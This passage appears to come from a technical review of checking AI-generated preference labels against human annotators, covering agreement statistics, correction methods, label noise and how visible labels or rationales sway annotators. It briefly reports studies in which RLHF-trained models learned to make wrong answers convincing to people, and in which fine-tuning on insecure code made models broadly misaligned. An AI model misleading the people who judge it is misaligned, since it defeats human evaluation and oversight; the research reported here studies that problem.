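With $g = 0.86$ and $h = 0.90$, this gives 95% again. But the result is sensitive to $h$, rising to about 97% if the annotators are actually right 88% of the time and falling to about 93% if they are right 92% of the time. Annotator errors also widen the sampling margin, which with 200 items is about 6 percentage points either way, compared with 3 for perfect checkers. The best remedy is to have experts judge some of the disagreements and a few of the agreements.

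The formula fails if the errors are correlated. Let $b$ be the share of items on which both the label and the annotator are wrong. Then agreement on a two-way choice is

$$g = 1 - (\text{label error rate}) - (\text{annotator error rate}) + 2b$$

If the annotators also get every mislabelled item wrong, $b$ is 5% in the running example and agreement rises to 95%. The check would then find none of the wrong labels, and every disagreement would be an annotator's mistake. Agreement can even be 95% when only 85% of the labels are right, if the annotators are right 90% of the time and make all their errors on mislabelled items.

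Annotators and models are likely to make the same errors when they share a bias, such as a preference for fluent or longer answers. Annotators may also repeat a model's error if they see its label before they decide. Adding more annotators with the same bias makes the agreement rate more precise but doesn't reveal the shared errors.

### Can a model stand in for an annotator?

Since people also disagree with one another, it may be unfair to expect a model to match every human label. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with individual annotators instead:

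1. At least three people label the same random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, they calculate how well the model agrees with the remaining people, and how well the person set aside does.
3. They count the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
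4. They run a statistical test of whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. They repeat this for every person and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

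Suppose the model agrees better with the others on 12 of 100 items, the person does better on 18, and they tie on 70. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.82 and $\rho^h$ is 0.88. With an allowance $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the model counts as beating this person by a wide margin, even though it did slightly worse. With an allowance of 0.1, it doesn't count as beating them, because the difference isn't statistically significant. Researchers should therefore choose $\varepsilon$ before they see the results.

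Six models, including GPT-4o, took the test on ten datasets. None passed the main version of the test on MT-Bench, the dataset most like preference pairs, but almost all passed on some simpler tasks, such as judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews. Weak human annotators can make the test too easy, so Calderon and colleagues recommend always reporting how well the annotators agree with each other.

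The test requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in large preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the model's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human and mixed panels. The model passes if there is good statistical evidence that including it raises disagreement by less than 10%.

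Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 47% with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 datasets. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The test worked well on one image dataset that also had trusted labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people on that dataset, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

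Passing the test means less on preference data, because alpha among the human annotators was below 0.2 in most of the datasets of preferences between generated outputs. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also point out that the test can't detect errors that people and the model share.

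A model can pass overall but fail for some groups of people. On a dataset of conversations rated for safety, four models passed with all annotators pooled. Only one, Gemma 3 12B, also passed separately for each of 13 demographic groups, while the other three failed for Latinx annotators. This matters for value-conflict items, where a minority's answers may reflect different priorities rather than mistakes.

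### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Even a model that fails these tests can help estimate what people would say about a whole dataset. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to measure the model's bias, then removes it from the model's average. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that this gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model.

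Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would choose the more honest of two responses:

1. A judge model labels 10,000 dilemmas and chooses the honest response in 80% of them.
2. People label another 200 dilemmas, drawn at random from the same source, and choose the honest response in 74%. The judge labels these too and chooses it in 82%.
3. The judge overstated the human figure by 8 percentage points on the shared sample, so the developer subtracts 8 points from 80% and gets 72%.

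The general formula, as given in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), is

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's average on the large set, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's and the human's labels on the $m$ shared items. The uncertainty comes mostly from the second term. If the judge and the people disagreed on 24 of the 200 items, the margin is about 4.7 points either way, compared with 6.1 for the human labels alone. The judge's labels are then worth about 130 extra human labels.

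Without the correction, the judge's labels would give a wrong estimate of 80%, with a margin of only 0.8 points. Cohen's kappa in this example is 0.65, which many researchers would call "substantial" agreement and use to justify relying on the judge's labels directly. In Arawjo's simulations with a biased judge and a kappa of 0.81, tests on the judge's yes-or-no scores found a difference between equally good conditions about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. On five-point scales, false findings were most common at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90.

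A poor judge could make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the judge's labels by a weight $\lambda$ in both terms and choosing $\lambda$ from the data. A useless judge gets a weight near 0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed weight, the estimate remains unbiased even if the judge is biased.

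Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

$N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of human labels, $N$ the total number of items, and $\rho$ the correlation between human and judge labels. In the example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.45, so with the best weight the 200 human labels are as informative as about 360 would be without the judge. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human labels for each condition, with 15 as an absolute minimum. If $\rho^2$ is below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. Developers must also choose the human-labelled items at random and keep them separate from any items used to improve the judge's prompt.

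Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human and machine ratings a study needs to reach a given precision. When $\rho^2$ is 0.7, 65 human ratings and 2,000 machine ratings give the same precision as 200 human ratings alone. However many machine ratings are added, the study still needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human ratings. Kim also suggests collecting more human ratings where the judge is less reliable, though this saved at most 13% in the cases studied. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend this to several judges with different costs, and send human labellers more of the items that the chosen judges are uncertain about.

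Another correction uses the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this correction stays unbiased in some cases where prediction-powered inference does not because the human-labelled set has a different mix of answers from the rest. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, they needed about 200 human labels to get an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge's accuracy can also differ between the models it assesses, so *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one human-labelled set for several models without justification.

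To estimate label error with prediction-powered inference, a developer needs a second source of machine judgements, because the original judge's judgements are the labels being checked. A different judge could flag likely errors across the whole dataset, and people could then check a random sample of flagged and unflagged pairs. But if the people are wrong in the same way as the labels, the estimate will be wrong too.

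### How much label noise training tolerates

Whether an error rate of 5% is acceptable depends on how much wrong labels harm the trained model. Researchers usually measure this by flipping a known share of labels and comparing the resulting models. The original labels already contain errors, so the baseline model with no flipped labels is also trained on noisy data.

In most experiments, preference training tolerates moderate random noise. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) tested the effect of noise on two tasks. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise reduced performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

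The size of the loss varies between experiments. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a DPO model's win rate against a fixed competitor fell only from 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped to 79.6% with 30% flipped. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), the trained model favoured the right response 63.6% of the time with no labels flipped, but only 55.2% of the time, not far above chance, with 40% flipped.

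*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares label noise with another common problem, too little training. The team trained small Qwen models on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates against a version trained for two passes over the unflipped data, so 50% meant equal quality. As the share of flipped labels rose in three steps, the win rate fell to 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5%. A model trained on the unflipped labels for only one pass scored 37.8%, so stopping early did more damage than the first two levels of noise.

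Reward models show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25% of the labels with random ones lowered the RewardBench score from 0.843 to 0.804, and replacing half lowered it to 0.757. These percentages aren't directly comparable with flip rates because a random label is sometimes right. When there are two options, replacing half the labels with random ones makes only about a quarter of all labels wrong.

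If a developer has estimated the error rate, they can build it into the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does this for labels that flip at random with a known probability $\varepsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the corrected loss as

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) - \varepsilon\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

The second term is the loss with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. For the replies about Daniel, the two losses were 0.474 and 0.974, so an error rate of 5% gives a corrected loss of 0.446. At an error rate of 50%, the denominator is zero, so the formula is undefined. Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels.

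Real errors are rarely that random. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that the chance of a wrong label differs from item to item, so a single error rate describes a dataset poorly. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels either at random or depending on response length. When at least 20% of the labels had length-dependent flips, a method designed to resist noise did worse than plain DPO. The 2024 experiments on noise rates found that different types of noise did similar harm. But a model can learn a consistent error as if it were a real preference, and averaging over more data won't remove it.

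Automatic tools give only a rough idea of how noisy existing datasets are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used one to flag 39% of the 321,600 human-labelled pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The tool flags a pair when its model rates the label as unlikely, and many flagged pairs may be close calls rather than errors.

Not every training method tolerates noise as well as preference training does. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied training on problems with checkable answers and found no safe level of noise. Wrong answers in 20–30% of the data measurably reduced performance, and even 10% made the model's reasoning noticeably shorter.

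For preference training, the difference between 2.7% and 9.0% random error probably matters little, so a developer who finds ten errors in 200 items may learn more from reading those errors than from checking another 800 items. If the errors were unrelated to length, the wrongly chosen response should be the longer one in about half of them. The chance that it would be longer in all ten or shorter in all ten is about 0.2%, so either result would point to a biased judge.

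## What agreement with human annotators does not show

Reading the errors helps only if the annotators noticed them, and a high agreement rate doesn't show that they did. Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that raters consistently give the same answer. It doesn't establish validity, which is whether that answer measures what the label is meant to measure.

When annotators checked the value-specific training sets that Arora and colleagues had built, they agreed more with each other on the set with the worse labels. They found honesty in the honesty set far more often than empathy in the empathy set. Yet the values that different annotators ticked for the same response overlapped more in the empathy set (0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in the honesty set (0.46).

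A score can also be high because it leaves out cases where the annotators disagreed. Arora and colleagues calculated a second precision figure that counts a value only if all three annotators ticked it. The average was 77.24%, slightly higher than when a tick from any one annotator was enough, even though requiring all three should be a harder test. It was higher because the calculation dropped every example on which the annotators had no value in common.

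### Approving a label that is already visible

The cheapest human check shows annotators the machine's label and asks whether it is right. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how seeing the label changes annotators' answers. Five crowd workers tagged each of 200 quotations from New York conversations about health and vaccine decisions, using a fixed list of themes. One group worked without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggested tags as plain text, as text attributed to AI, or already highlighted on the form. A tag counted if at least three of the five workers chose it.

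| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's tags that three of five workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's tags that all five workers also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the workers' tags | 0.47 | 0.79 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and surplus tags. The 0.79 is for plain-text suggestions. GPT-4's tags were identical in both columns, so the score improved only because the human answers used to grade them changed. That change also affected what the data seemed to show. Workers who did not see the suggestions found 4 quotations in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while those who saw them found 19.

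Some of that shift may be a real improvement, since people overlook things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators working through large batches often found only about half the cases of a label, and a model found some that they had missed. This explanation is weaker for preference pairs, where the annotator has to choose one of two responses and doesn't have to remember a long list of labels. In the New York experiment, workers who saw the suggestions took longer per quotation, partly because they had an extra question to answer, and most ended up more confident.

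Disagreeing with a visible label can also take more effort than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company emissions tables. Half of them had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and this group rejected fewer figures than the other half. People with a favourable view of AI let more errors through, while a bonus for the most accurate workers made no real difference. Requiring a written reason only from annotators who reject the label would probably also reduce rejections.

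### Assertive wording

Even annotators who see no label can be swayed by how a response is written. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models answer in a cautious or an assertive tone. Crowd workers, who were told to look things up online, then marked factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.

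| Tone | Factual errors according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers put the three tones in the reverse order. Cautious answers contained fewer errors, perhaps because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers thought they contained the most. The researchers' ratings aren't neutral, because they knew what they were testing, but that knowledge alone hardly seems enough to explain a gap of 22 percentage points for assertive answers.

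In an earlier round of the same project, crowd workers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale, which Hosking and colleagues call good. Annotators can score this high while missing most of the errors if they miss the same ones.

Workers' judgements on one criterion also affect their judgements on others. The team sometimes showed workers an answer to a different question, which should count as irrelevant but no less factual. Workers marked these answers down for factual errors and self-contradiction too. Someone who finds the honest reply about Daniel preachy might therefore rate it as less accurate, and separate scores for honesty and helpfulness may partly reflect one overall impression.

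Training can make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for convincing people may learn to make wrong answers convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning on a reward based on human preferences. The training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. A human check that worked on an older model's responses may therefore miss more errors in a newer model's responses.

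### Can a rationale sell a wrong label?

A rationale is persuasive writing attached to a label, so it could lead annotators to approve labels they would otherwise reject. The closest test is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had prepared search results, quoted evidence, reasoning and a verdict. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different combinations of these or none of them. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, where its verdict was right 60.5% of the time.

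On sentences where the verdict was wrong, people working alone were correct 61.5% of the time. People who saw the verdict with the evidence and reasoning did significantly worse. Those who saw only the verdict did worse too, but the drop was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the idea that reasoning makes a wrong verdict more persuasive, although a significant drop in one group and a non-significant drop in another don't prove that the two groups differ. A wrong verdict shown with only a confidence score also misled people.

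The group that saw only the search results and quoted evidence did best overall. Its accuracy was 79.3% when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for people working alone, and no lower than theirs when the fact-checker was wrong. For a preference pair, the equivalent would be to highlight the line about junior staff and the line about the upheld complaint, without saying which letter was preferred.

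Labels on dilemmas have no such answer key, so it is easier to see how a longer explanation changes people's answers than whether it makes them worse. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people classified short news extracts as left, centre or right. They then saw GPT-4's label with either a one-sentence explanation or a longer one in bullet points, and could change their answer. They changed 14 of 186 answers after a short explanation and 37 of 186 after a long one. Among people who had disagreed with GPT-4 at first, 15% adopted its label after a short explanation and 42% after a long one.

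After participants saw the explanations, agreement between them rose from 0.18 to 0.28, but their answers matched the reference labels no more often than before. Of the 51 changed answers, 19 moved to the reference label, 19 moved away from it, and 13 went from one non-matching label to another. The reference labels are debatable because they were based on each publisher's political leaning, and a left-leaning publisher can print a neutral article. No group saw GPT-4's label without an explanation, so the experiment compares long explanations with short ones and can't show what any explanation adds.

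The effect also appears with older models and with moral questions. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people who read a wrong explanation from GPT-3.5 judged 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% for people who had no help. Giving people an argument for each side raised accuracy on these claims to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims that GPT-3.5 had explained correctly. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgement on each of two classic trolley dilemmas after reading a model's counterargument. Annotators' answers to a dilemma may therefore depend on which rationale they read, although a reversal isn't necessarily a mistake.

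Other studies found weaker or opposite effects. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw model-written explanations overruled 16.2% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 37.5% for people who saw its predicted probabilities, but the differences between conditions narrowly missed statistical significance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants followed correct advice far more often than incorrect advice, and some used the explanations to find errors in the AI's logic. Explanations seem to help people who check them against the evidence but mislead others. Annotators who are paid by the item have little reason to put in the effort of checking.

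### Who the annotators are

Two careful annotators who see no label or rationale can still answer differently, partly because their personal habits differ. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) studies annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task with little moral content. In one dataset, three annotators leaned slightly towards "it follows", while a fourth chose "neutral" for 52% of items. Replacing one person on a small team can therefore change the labels.

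Preferences also differ between countries and groups. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. The ranking of the models depended on which group's ratings were used. High agreement among annotators from one country is therefore weak evidence of what people elsewhere would choose.

Similar responses can also hide disagreement among annotators. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. When every candidate answer reflects similar values, annotators cannot express a different view, and they may agree on the best-written one. The team therefore prompted models to give different answers before collecting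 Community Alignment, a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons. If two letters for Daniel both leave out the complaint, annotators might agree closely on which is better even if they would have disagreed about whether to mention it.

A judge model can hide variation of this kind even after it has passed a human check. The judge in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories. On stories from newer models, people chose the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, with a lot of variation between individuals, while the judge chose it 98.3% of the time. The judge matched people's choices in only 64.9% of cases.

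### What a majority label removes

Suppose 100 people compare the two honest letters for Daniel, and 55 prefer the letter that gives only his post and dates, while 45 prefer the one that mentions the complaint. A majority label records the first letter as chosen, just as it would if the split were 99 to 1.

The label doesn't even reliably reflect the majority's preference. A random panel of five people voting on this pair will side with the minority about 41% of the time. An individual annotator will disagree with the best possible label 45% of the time, so low agreement on such an item doesn't mean that anyone made a mistake.

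Disagreement still has several possible causes, and some are faults. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the disagreements in human-labelled preference data into four broad classes: unclear tasks, differences over style, differences over refusals, and annotation errors. They found that standard reward models don't reliably distinguish a divided vote from a unanimous one, and that judge models tend to pick a clear winner even when people are split. For the letters, a developer could ask annotators for a short reason, which would help separate errors ("I didn't see that HR upheld the complaint") from different priorities ("he has already been punished").

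Keeping all the answers allows a reward model to train on soft labels. With a label of 0.55, it learns to give the two letters nearly equal scores. The dataset also keeps its hardest items. Filtering out pairs with low agreement would remove many of the conflicts that a value-conflict dataset is meant to provide.

A single percentage can still hide how people disagree. The 55% could come from two equally large groups, one with 80% in favour of the shorter letter and the other with 30%, or from people who are all nearly undecided and would answer differently next week. To tell these cases apart, developers can keep each person's answers, record relevant background, and ask some people the same question twice. They should also let people answer that neither option is clearly right. Lee and colleagues included "Ambiguous" as an answer in CLASH because one person can be torn between two values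 even when the situation is clear, which is different from two people disagreeing.

Even the full distribution of annotators' judgments doesn't determine what the assistant should do. A developer might follow the majority, let the user decide, or protect third parties even when most annotators wouldn't. But the distribution shows how many people would object to the developer's choice, and which ones.

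### What lay annotators cannot check

Some errors can't be seen without the right knowledge, however many people look. Participants in the emissions experiment caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the annotation rules to spot. In another table the AI's figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21% of people got it right. Every participant saw the AI's figure, so the results don't show how much better people would have done without it.

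Lay annotators can see whether a letter about Daniel mentions the complaint or praises his work with junior staff. They probably can't say whether the new firm could sue over the warm letter, whether the user's employer allows staff to disclose an HR finding, or whether safeguarding specialists would consider this kind of complaint a warning sign. These are factual questions, and an annotator who guesses wrong may prefer a letter they would reject if they knew the answer.

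Experts can settle many factual questions, but not which values should take priority. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned to advise doctors from a medical ethicist's verdicts on training cases. It needed one answer for each case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and ethicists disagree about principles as well as cases. At best, the system could predict what its trainer would say. Likewise, a model trained on labels from a few employment lawyers could at best predict what those lawyers would say Daniel's colleague ought to do.

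### What an imperfect check still catches

Human validation is still useful because many faults are obvious. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong question, workers rated them below the other answer more than 97% of the time. People who can do that will also notice a broken prompt, two identical letters or a response that stops mid-sentence. If several of them misread the same instruction, it probably needs rewriting.

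Blind checks can also expose a judge's systematic errors. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's tags for one theme, health education and support from community organisations, had an F1 of 0.20 against those of unaided workers. GPT-4 may have understood the theme differently, but the researchers would have had much less reason to suspect this if they had compared its tags only with those of workers who saw its suggestions. Comparing GPT-4 with another model would also have revealed less, because its tags matched Llama's better (0.62) than they matched people's (0.47).

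People tend to approve a label they are shown, so their approval is weak evidence that the label is right. Rejection is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong with it, so the few tags that annotators rejected in the Value Conflict Dilemma set probably deserve more attention than the many they confirmed.

### What a dataset paper should report

A paper that reports only that "humans agreed with 95% of our labels" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the number. The table lists what to report in addition to the sample size, sampling method and agreement statistics. The right-hand column applies each entry to the pair of honest letters for Daniel.

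| What to report | For the two honest letters |
|---|---|
| The exact question behind each result | Separate results for "Does either letter deceive the firm?", "Which values does each serve?" and "Which should the assistant write?" |
| What annotators saw, and when | Both letters in random order, with the label and rationale hidden until after the first answer |
| Who answered | Number of people, countries, recruitment and pay, with employment lawyers and HR staff counted separately |
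| All the answers | Votes for each letter by group, plus "either is fine" and "can't tell" |
| Exclusions | How many people and items the developer dropped, and why |
| Surface differences | Length and tone of each letter, and results for a version that matches them |
| Planted errors | How many people approved the misleading letter when the form marked it as the better one |
| The judge | Model, version and prompt, with a new human check if any of them or the type of response changes |
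| The policy | Which value the developer put first, and who decided |

The easiest improvement is to change when annotators see the model's output. *WhoSaidIt* revealed it only after annotators had made their own judgement, which gives an independent answer and shows how many people change their minds. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) showed its reviewers two conflicting outputs, so they had no single suggestion to accept. For the letters, reviewers could be shown a rationale for each side, though experience with GPT-3.5 suggests that a good argument for the wrong side will mislead some people.

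Developers can test how much an approval rate reveals by planting wrong labels and measuring how often annotators approve them. Suppose annotators approve 95% of right labels and 69% of wrong ones. The 69% is the share of rule-based errors that people missed in the emissions experiment. These annotators would approve 94% of labels in a dataset where 5% are wrong and 90% in one where 20% are wrong. Without planted errors, both rates would look reassuring, even though the second dataset has four times the error rate. Developers can also show a wrong label to some annotators with its rationale and to others without it, to measure directly how much the rationale raises approval.

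Rationales need their own check, because people can approve a label for reasons missing from the rationale. An annotator may prefer the honest reply about Daniel because it protects the trainees, yet approve a label whose rationale is that the reply is well formatted. Asking whether people like the rationale isn't enough either. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people rated an AI's annotations and a human's about equally, sentence by sentence, but preferred the AI's overall by 43.9% to 23.4%, apparently for their style and structure. Annotators should instead rate the rationale's soundness, coverage and support for the label.

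Approved labels and sound rationales don't predict how a model trained on them will behave. The annotators who checked the sets built by Arora and colleagues read single responses from existing datasets, so they could not have foreseen that models trained and prompted for the values in those sets would become more validating towards users. Showing that data changes behaviour requires training a model on it and testing that model in situations unlike the ones the annotators saw.

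## How explanation text can change what a model learns

If two models train on the same prompts and chosen responses but behave differently after only one also trains on rationales, the rationales may have had any of several effects. They may have shown which feature of the examples matters, added training signal that had little to do with their logic, let the model work through the problem before answering, or supplied content that the responses lacked. These possibilities lead to different predictions. If a rationale only adds signal, scrambling its words should do little harm. If it helps by letting the model work through the problem, the model has to write it out each time to benefit. Researchers have tested such predictions by changing one property of the text at a time, mostly on small models and on questions with a checkable answer.

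### Choosing between features that fit equally well

When two features always occur together in training, examples alone can't show a model which one to follow. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) created this problem on purpose in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. Their agents moved around a simulated room and earned a reward for picking the object that differed from the rest. During training, that object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by attending to any one of them. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape, another a unique texture, and the last was not unique in any way.

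Agents trained on rewards alone tended to pick the unique colour, the easiest feature for them to learn. Other agents also had to predict a short explanation that referred to only one feature. In the test, they followed that feature more than 85% of the time, even when it was shape or texture. The rewards favoured no feature in any condition, and the agents needed no explanations at test time, so the difference must have come from the explanations they had learned to predict.

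The paper's other experiments make some simpler accounts of the benefit unlikely. Explanations drawn at random from other rooms didn't help at all, so practice at producing sentences wasn't enough. Training the agents to reconstruct the images they received didn't replace explanations either, even though it supplies far more information than a sentence does. Agents also gained nothing from receiving explanations as input, perhaps because an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict.

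These agents learned by trial and error, whereas SFT trains a model to copy fixed responses. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with agents that only imitated an expert's recorded actions, and these agents also followed whichever feature their explanations had named. The original experiment had just three training runs per condition, but chance is unlikely to explain why the agents followed the right feature for each kind of explanation. A bigger limitation is that the agents, unlike a pretrained language model, started with no knowledge of language and learned a small vocabulary through many repetitions.

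Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, provide a framework for comparing such experiments. Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that are probable given the inputs $X$ and targets $Y$:

$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) \propto p(Y \mid X, \theta)\,p(\theta)$$

An explanation can be a target that the model learns to produce, an input that it reads, or a change to the prior $p(\theta)$, which is how plausible each solution is before the model sees any data. These roles overlap. In a simple regression, for example, a teacher can move a student's estimate to any value by adding one well-chosen data point or by changing the prior. The agents in the simulated room were trained to produce explanations, but the effect was the same as a prior that favoured one feature.

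Hase and Bansal preferred to use explanations as inputs, and built an artificial task to test this. Each item was a sequence of 20 numbers, and its label depended on whether one number appeared more often than another. The pair of numbers to count varied across 500 groups of items. A RoBERTa model trained on 5,000 items without explanations scored below 65%. When it could retrieve explanations written for other items in the group, it scored about 98%. Training on ten times as many items without explanations raised accuracy only to 87%.

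In an experiment by Hase and Bansal, explanations did not help a model choose between two features that always matched in the training data. Two pairs of numbers always indicated the same label, although only one pair determined it. Even when explanations named the right pair, test accuracy stayed near 75%. A model can get that score by answering "yes" whenever either pair indicates "yes", because that answer is right on the half of test items where the pairs agree and on half of the others. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations can help a model choose between such features only if it can already interpret the explanations.

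This may explain the different results. In the simulated room, an agent had to detect a shape to predict the word for it, so learning the explanation forced it to represent the right feature. In the number task, the explanation was a few more numbers at the end of a sequence, and the training data didn't penalise misreading them. A current language model already associates "misleads the new employer" with particular passages in a letter, so a rationale about Daniel should be closer to the simulated-room case. But the model may already have learned enough to make the rationale redundant. Hase and Bansal found no significant improvement from looking up explanations on three real datasets, and one of their conditions for success is that the explanation must help the model infer something it couldn't get as easily from the input.

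### A stated purpose for insecure code

Examples can also leave it unclear why an assistant did something, and stating the purpose can change what a model learns from them. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) discusses a control in which the training prompts gave an educational context for the insecure code. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, but they still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data.

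The equivalent for Daniel would be a dataset of misleading references in which every user says they need bad examples for a course on hiring. A model could fit this data by learning to supply examples on request, without learning to deceive employers.

This test does not isolate the effect of explanation, because the purpose also changes what the assistant is doing. Giving insecure code to someone who asked for it is not sabotage. The protection was also incomplete, since some of the misalignment returned when a system prompt stated "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", although the original model showed none with the same prompt.

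*Conditional misalignment* (2026) links this gap to which model wrote the training responses. When GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code that GPT-4.1 had written, with prompts that stated the educational purpose, the misalignment rate was 0% even on questions with a classroom framing. Training on the model's own code without the stated purpose still produced broad misalignment. An experiment that adds a reason and also has a different model rewrite the responses therefore changes two things that can affect the result.

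### Extra training signal

A model can benefit from training on rationales even if it doesn't write any when it is used. When Wadhwa and colleagues put rationales after the answers in the training data, GPT-2's score on common-sense questions rose from 63.1% to 70.9%.

To find out what in the text produced the gain, the team shuffled the tokens of each rationale into random order and trained again.

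| GPT-2 on common-sense questions | Rationale before the answer | Rationale after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Shuffled | 34.6% | 69.6% |

When the rationale came after the answer, shuffling it lowered accuracy by at most three points in any of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and training on the shuffled rationales still gave higher accuracy than training on answers alone. When the shuffled rationale came before the answer, accuracy fell sharply in all nine, because the model had to write the shuffled text and then base its answer on it. On QuaRel, where the questions have two options, GPT-2 scored 32.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to give a valid answer.

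Rationales placed after the answer also kept helping until more than about 60% of their tokens were masked, and beyond that they had no effect. When the rationales came before the answer, masking 60% of their tokens left the model worse off than having no rationales.

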